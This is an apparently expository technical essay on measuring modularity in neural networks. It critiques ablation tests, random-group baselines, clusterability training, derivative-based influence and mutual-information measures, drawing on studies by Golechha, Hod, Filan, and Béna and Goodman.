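*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary et al., 2025), an earlier version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, uses two kinds of ablation. The ON-intervention keeps one cluster and sets the activations of all the others to zero. If the network still classifies an input correctly, that cluster is sufficient for that input. The OFF-intervention sets one cluster's activations to zero and keeps the rest. If the network now misclassifies the input, that cluster was necessary for it.

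A cluster that handles a class alone should be sufficient and necessary for it. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with four clusters, Golechha and colleagues found one such cluster for deer and another for trucks. A third cluster did well on ships by itself and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. The intact network was over 95% accurate on every class. That is very high for a network with one convolutional layer, so Golechha and colleagues probably measured it on training images.

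A cluster can pass both interventions for a class without recognizing anything. Suppose it adds about the same amount to the score for "deer" on every image, and without this amount the deer score would be too low to compete with the other classes. With the cluster off, the network never answers "deer", so accuracy on deer falls to zero. With only this cluster on, the network answers "deer" for every image, so accuracy on deer is 100%, though overall accuracy is 10%. Counting how many other images the network calls deer would reveal this, as would replacing the cluster's activations with their averages, which would barely change accuracy.

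Both interventions also miss dependence that enters through the inputs. The two-input network from earlier sections computes $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ in one cluster and $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ in the other. Switching off the second hidden neuron sets $y_2$ to zero and leaves $y_1$ unchanged. Ablating only hidden neurons therefore shows that each cluster is sufficient and necessary for its own output, but not that each output depends on both inputs. Detecting that dependence also requires changing the inputs that belong to the other cluster.

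### Comparison with random groups of the same size

Switching off a quarter of a layer's neurons usually does some harm no matter which ones are chosen, so Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compare each cluster with random groups. They divide an ordinary trained network by spectral clustering, then split each cluster by layer because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things. They switch off each resulting group, record the drop in accuracy, and do the same for 19 random groups of equal size from the same layer.

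They summarize the comparison in two ways. If group $i$ has percentile $p_i$ among the random groups, with low values for the most harmful removals, the Fisher statistic is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln p_i.$$

The statistic averages 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups, and is higher if unusually many of them are very important. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the drop for a cluster and $\mu$ is the average drop for its random groups. It is above 1 if the typical cluster matters more than a random group.

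The two can disagree because the logarithm gives most weight to the lowest percentiles. Suppose three of ten clusters do more harm than all their random groups, and the other seven do less harm than all of theirs. The Fisher statistic is then 1.12, above the random value, even though most clusters do less harm than random groups. The table covers clusters found from the weights of the whole network. The last column applies the effect measure to the difference between the most and least affected class.

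| Network | Fisher statistic, accuracy drop | Effect measure, accuracy drop | Effect measure, range across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Every network has more highly important clusters than expected by chance, but in three of the five networks the typical cluster matters less than a random group. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, an effect measure of 0.68 means that removing a typical cluster does roughly half the harm of removing a random group. Every value in the last column is below 1, so the clusters are less tied to particular classes than random groups are.

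Hod and colleagues found more coherence with a different test. They generated an image that excites a group of neurons as strongly as possible and measured the group's total activation. Clusters often reached higher totals than random groups, which suggests that their neurons respond to related features. But this total grows with the size of the incoming weights, so in a plain ReLU network, rescaling the weights could raise it without changing the function the network computes.

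The comparison with random groups is good at finding idle clusters. Removing a cluster of dead neurons or an isolated group does almost no harm, whereas a random group of the same size usually includes some working neurons. The comparison doesn't detect whether clusters depend on one another. Removing a cluster whose output every other cluster needs would cause the largest drop in performance, so that cluster would count as highly important. Hod and colleagues present their measures as a way to screen for groups worth studying and note that the method doesn't identify relationships between groups.

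### High scores without more specialization

The clearest case of a high score followed by a disappointing functional result comes from Golechha and colleagues. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the within-cluster share $C$ of Pythia-70m to about 0.95 or more for every number of clusters they tried:

| Clusters | Random value | Before fine-tuning | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
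| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

The ablation results come from other models, and the paper's conclusions from them changed between versions. The introduction to the February 2025 version claimed that training for clusterability made models easier to interpret "by producing specialized clusters", and the results section supported this with the CIFAR-10 ablations and similar ones on GPT-2 Small. The later version adds ablations of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. It concludes that clusters in networks trained for clusterability are no more specialized than those in ordinary networks, though they still form smaller circuits.

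In the CIFAR-10 ablations, any division of a layer into four blocks of 16 neurons will leave some blocks more useful for deer and others for trucks. Specialization in the trained clusters is therefore evidence for the method only if it exceeds that of similar blocks in a network trained without the reward for $C$.

The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret because the paper explains the same chart in two incompatible ways. The researchers took samples that the intact model predicted correctly, tested them with only one of the four clusters on at a time, and sorted them by a number $N$ from 1 to 4. The main text treats $N$ as the number of clusters a sample needs. An appendix, which describes the calculation step by step, defines $N$ as the number of clusters that fail when used alone.

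| N | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cluster is enough | One cluster fails alone, and each of the other three succeeds |
| 2 | Two clusters are needed | Two fail alone, and each of the other two succeeds |
| 3 | Three clusters are needed | Three fail alone, and one succeeds |
| 4 | All four are needed | None succeeds alone |

Samples with $N = 1$ were common in the model trained for clusterability. Under the main text's reading, a single cluster handled each of these samples. Under the appendix's reading, any of three clusters could handle each one, so the clusters were redundant, and a sample that only one specialized cluster could handle would have $N = 3$. The appendix is probably right, since it gives the actual procedure and its reading fits the later version's conclusion better.

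The same experiment gives some evidence that the clusters became less dependent on one another. About 30% of samples in the ordinary model had $N = 4$, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. So for nearly all samples in the clustered model, at least one cluster could do the task without the other three. Clusters can be functionally separate without being specialized, for example if each has learned to do the whole task.

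However, the experiment switches off only parts of the MLP layers. The attention layers, which the training objective doesn't penalize, keep running and may predict many words without any MLP cluster. A run with all four clusters off would show how often this happens. If the clustered model still predicted most of these samples correctly, the 1% figure would mean that the MLP clusters had become less important for these samples, and it would be little evidence that the clusters are independent.

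A similar explanation can account for the clustered network's smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that weren't needed for a given class and counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters than the clustered network's, which were therefore about 38% smaller. The weights between clusters make up about 1% of the clustered network. Removing them could account for the whole reduction only if a circuit in the ordinary network contained at most about 3% of that network's weights.

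Otherwise, some of the reduction must come from the large dense layer before the clustered one. A circuit that uses a single cluster needs only 16 of that layer's 64 outputs, and so only a quarter of its weights. A circuit could need only one cluster because each class has its own, or because every cluster has a copy of the same features and the pruning can discard three of the copies. The size of the circuits doesn't distinguish between these cases, but comparing the circuits for different classes might. If the deer and truck circuits use different clusters, and the features in those clusters differ, the smaller size reflects specialization.

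In the transformer trained on modular addition, every component became completely clusterable, but the embeddings had nearly the same frequency pattern that other researchers had found in an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues conclude that both networks learned the same algorithm. A network can therefore score perfectly on clusterability without solving the task in a new way.

These results show a high $C$ without the expected specialization, but they don't identify what produced the high score. Rescaling, features copied by unpenalized layers, and communication through attention or normalization are possible explanations in at least some of the models. It is also possible that the clusters really are separate and the tasks have no natural division into four parts.

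### Two modules that need to share one bit

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) uses a task that does have a natural division. The network consists of two modules of 100 neurons each. All the neurons in a module connect to one another, and the network runs for five time steps, so activations can pass back and forth. Each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network has to name one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and one is even. Each module can therefore recognize its own digit and receive from the other module only whether the other digit is odd or even.

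The researchers control structural modularity through the fraction $p$ of possible connections that exist between the modules. Counting connections and ignoring their strengths, Newman's modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

Q is 0 when the two modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules, when no connections between them remain. If all the connections between hidden neurons have the same weight, the n-cut used to measure clusterability is $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that remain. This equals $1-2Q$, so one can convert values of Q to n-cuts.

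| p | Connections in each direction | Q | Share of a module's edge weight that crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.18 | about 1,760 | 0.35 | 15% |
| 0.11 | about 1,100 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01% |

They measured specialization in three ways:

- **Bottleneck.** Each module's output passes through five neurons. After training, the researchers freeze the network, retrain only the weights that read those five neurons, and test how well they identify each digit.
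- **Weight masks.** They search for the 5% of the network's weights that best identify one digit, and count how many of these weights lie in each module.
- **Correlation.** They keep one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar a module's activations remain.

A module is specialized if the result is high for its own digit and low for the other. The bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49. The weight-mask measure rose earlier, but only slightly until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, a network could have little or no specialization by any of the measures, even though only 15% of a module's edge weight crossed to the other module. In the pruned networks of Filan and colleagues, about 70% of a typical cluster's edge weight goes outside the cluster, though those networks have 12 clusters and a different design.

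The published version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025 and makes the same point with smaller modules of 25 neurons. It keeps the correlation measure, replaces the bottleneck measure with a separate network trained to read digits from a module's activations, and replaces weight masks with ablation. Its new formula also corrects for chance, so a module that always recognizes its own digit and only guesses the other, with 10% accuracy, scores 1 instead of 0.82. Specialization was still weak at $Q$ above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum $Q$.

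The published version also tests when specialization appears. Specialization was stronger when modules had few neurons or few connections between them, and weaker when the two digits were often the same. When both modules received both images, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits. When each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one module often supplied every answer and so had to recognize both digits. Cluster structure is only one of several conditions that affect specialization, and a penalty on weights between clusters doesn't control the others.

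The result also depends on when one runs the test. In networks with many connections between the modules, specialization dropped immediately after the modules first communicated. A test at an early time step could therefore detect specialization that is gone by the end. In a feed-forward network, one should similarly repeat the test at several depths.

These networks are tiny, and the researchers imposed the sparse connections instead of training for a clusterability score, so the results don't show gradient descent exploiting a score. They show that a network can have good structure and still share function on a task designed to be easy to divide. If the weights in this network were equal, $C$ would be $1/(1+p)$. A $C$ of 0.983, the value for Pythia-70m with two clusters, would correspond to $p = 0.017$ and $Q = 0.48$, just below the point where two of the measures began to rise. The comparison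 is loose because the models are so different and $C$ can be high when many small weights cross between clusters instead of a few large ones.

### Derivatives between clusters

Ablation measures what happens when a cluster disappears. To measure how much one cluster influences another during normal operation, one can calculate the derivative of the first cluster's outputs with respect to the second cluster's inputs. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of input $x_i$, the influence of that input on output $y_o$ is

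$$I_{io} = \sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The crossing share is the sum of $I_{io}$ over pairs in different clusters, divided by the sum over all pairs. It is 0 if no output responds to small changes in another cluster's inputs.

In the two-input network, whenever an output is active, its derivatives with respect to both inputs have size 1, so the crossing share is 1/2 when the standard deviations are equal. None of the studies above used this derived measure, but it responds correctly to most of the degenerate solutions described earlier. Rescaling hidden neurons doesn't change it, because it doesn't change the function. Dead neurons add nothing, whatever their outgoing weights. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies every influence by 100, which cancels in the ratio. If the contributions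 of two paths cancel out, the derivative is zero, even though the weight graph still shows two strong connections.

The crossing share depends on which variables the derivative is taken with respect to. In the example with an unpenalized layer that computes $u_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1-x_2$, it is 0 with respect to $u_1$ and $u_2$ but 1/2 with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The derivative should therefore be taken with respect to the network's actual inputs wherever those can be assigned to clusters. They can't be assigned in an image classifier where every cluster needs the whole image, so there the derivative has to be taken with respect to the activations of a hidden layer.

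Derivatives between hidden neurons are not protected from rescaling in the same way. Dividing the activation of neuron $i$ by $c$ multiplies the derivative of every later neuron with respect to it by $c$. To correct for this, one can use

$$I_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are activations and neurons that never vary are left out. The changes in the standard deviations then cancel the change in the derivative. This removes the effect of stretching individual neurons but not of mixing them, which attention heads allow because their value and output matrices are linear. A measure taken from the network's inputs to its outputs is unaffected by any internal change that preserves the function. For the same reason, it can't show how the computation is organized inside.

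Derivatives can also miss large effects because they describe only small changes. For example, when RMS normalization acts on two coordinates from different clusters, both equal to 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the second coordinate is −0.5. If the second coordinate is 7 instead, the derivative is only −0.028, even though the first output is now 0.2, down from 1.41 when the second coordinate is 0. Similarly, if another cluster switches off a ReLU neuron, the derivative of the neuron's output with respect to that cluster is zero, even though the cluster caused the output to be zero. Replacing the other cluster's inputs with those from a different example and measuring how much the outputs change detects both effects.

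### Information shared between clusters

In the published version of their work, Béna and Goodman take their definition of a module partly from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One of his criteria is information encapsulation, which means that a module has limited access to information outside itself. This criterion is close to functional separation and suggests measuring dependence in bits.

The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Rescaling either variable doesn't change it. But mutual information between clusters is different from dependence between them. Suppose clusters A and B each receive one bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and we want to know what A's output tells us about B's input. The last column of the table assumes we already know A's input.

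| A's output | Inputs | A depends on B | Information about B's input | The same, given A's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's bit | Independent | No | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A's bit | Always equal | No | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 if the bits differ | Independent | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| B's bit | Always equal | Yes | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Ordinary mutual information gives the wrong answer in the second and third rows. Conditioning on A's input corrects both, but no measure based only on these observations can distinguish the second row from the fourth, because A's output is the same in both rows for every example. Telling them apart requires changing B's bit while holding A's fixed. Information measures therefore need interventions, or data in which the clusters' inputs vary independently.

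Continuous activations create another problem. If A outputs $x_1 + 0.001x_2$ without noise, $x_2$ can be calculated exactly from that output and $x_1$, however small the weight. Adding noise to the output gives a more sensible answer. If $x_2$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, then once $x_1$ is known, the output carries about 0.00007 bits about $x_2$ when the weight is 0.001 and 3.3 bits when it is 1. The result depends on the noise level, which has to be reported and set relative to each activation's variation. Otherwise, rescaling the activations would change the score again.

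A cluster can also contain information that the network never uses. Béna and Goodman found that when they retrained a module's whole readout, it identified digits very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, so they added the five-neuron bottleneck. A powerful network trained to extract information from a cluster may likewise show what can be recovered from the cluster's activations rather than what the cluster computes.

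The amount of information a module receives doesn't determine how much that information matters. In the two-digit task, one bit from the other module can decide which digit the network should name, so a one-bit limit would still permit complete dependence on that decision. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes about 3.3 bits, so modules that can identify both digits have received more than the task requires. Measuring information can reveal this unnecessary communication, but finding out what each bit does still requires ablation.

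### When ablation misleads

Ablation also has critics. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites neuroscience research arguing that single-lesion studies can fail to identify causes or give biased answers. The criticism extends to double dissociations, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and damage to another area impairs a different one. Researchers have often treated this pattern as strong evidence for separate modules.

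Redundancy is the simplest problem, and removing clusters in pairs can detect it. The table shows hypothetical increases in task loss for two clusters, A and B.

| Relationship | A off | B off | Both off | Both minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Each useless without the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The last column shows both duplication and mutual dependence, which removing one cluster at a time would miss. Testing every pair is practical, since four clusters have six pairs and 12 clusters have 66. The calculation works best on the network's raw scores, because the changes in loss from removing separate clusters don't always add up. Accuracy is worse, since it can't keep falling once the network gets everything wrong, and two separate clusters could then appear to depend on each other.

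Compensation is a harder problem. The rest of the network can make up for a removed cluster, as in self-repair in language models, so the cluster looks less important than it was. Keeping the normalization divisor fixed removes only part of this effect. Measuring the other clusters' activations as well as the final output helps find the rest, because a cluster can compensate only by changing its activations.

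Setting activations to zero can also exaggerate dependence. In the earlier example of a signal that a bias could replace, the sending neuron's activation averages 5 and barely varies. Zeroing it changes the receiving neuron's total by 10, which is 50 times the typical variation of 0.2. The receiving cluster may then fail because this total is far outside its usual range, even though the cluster needed only a constant from the sending neuron. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another example, avoids this problem.

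The ON-intervention is especially prone to this problem because it replaces most of a layer at once. A cluster that fails when all the others are set to zero may work well when they are set to their average activations. Using values from another example keeps each cluster's activations realistic, but the combination may never occur in the data, such as activations for a truck's wheels together with those for a deer's antlers.

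These objections affect positive and negative results differently. If changing cluster B's inputs to other realistic values alters what cluster A computes, A depends on B in at least those cases. If nothing changes, the test shows independence only for the inputs and replacements tested. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing a dependence that appears on one input in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 inputs.
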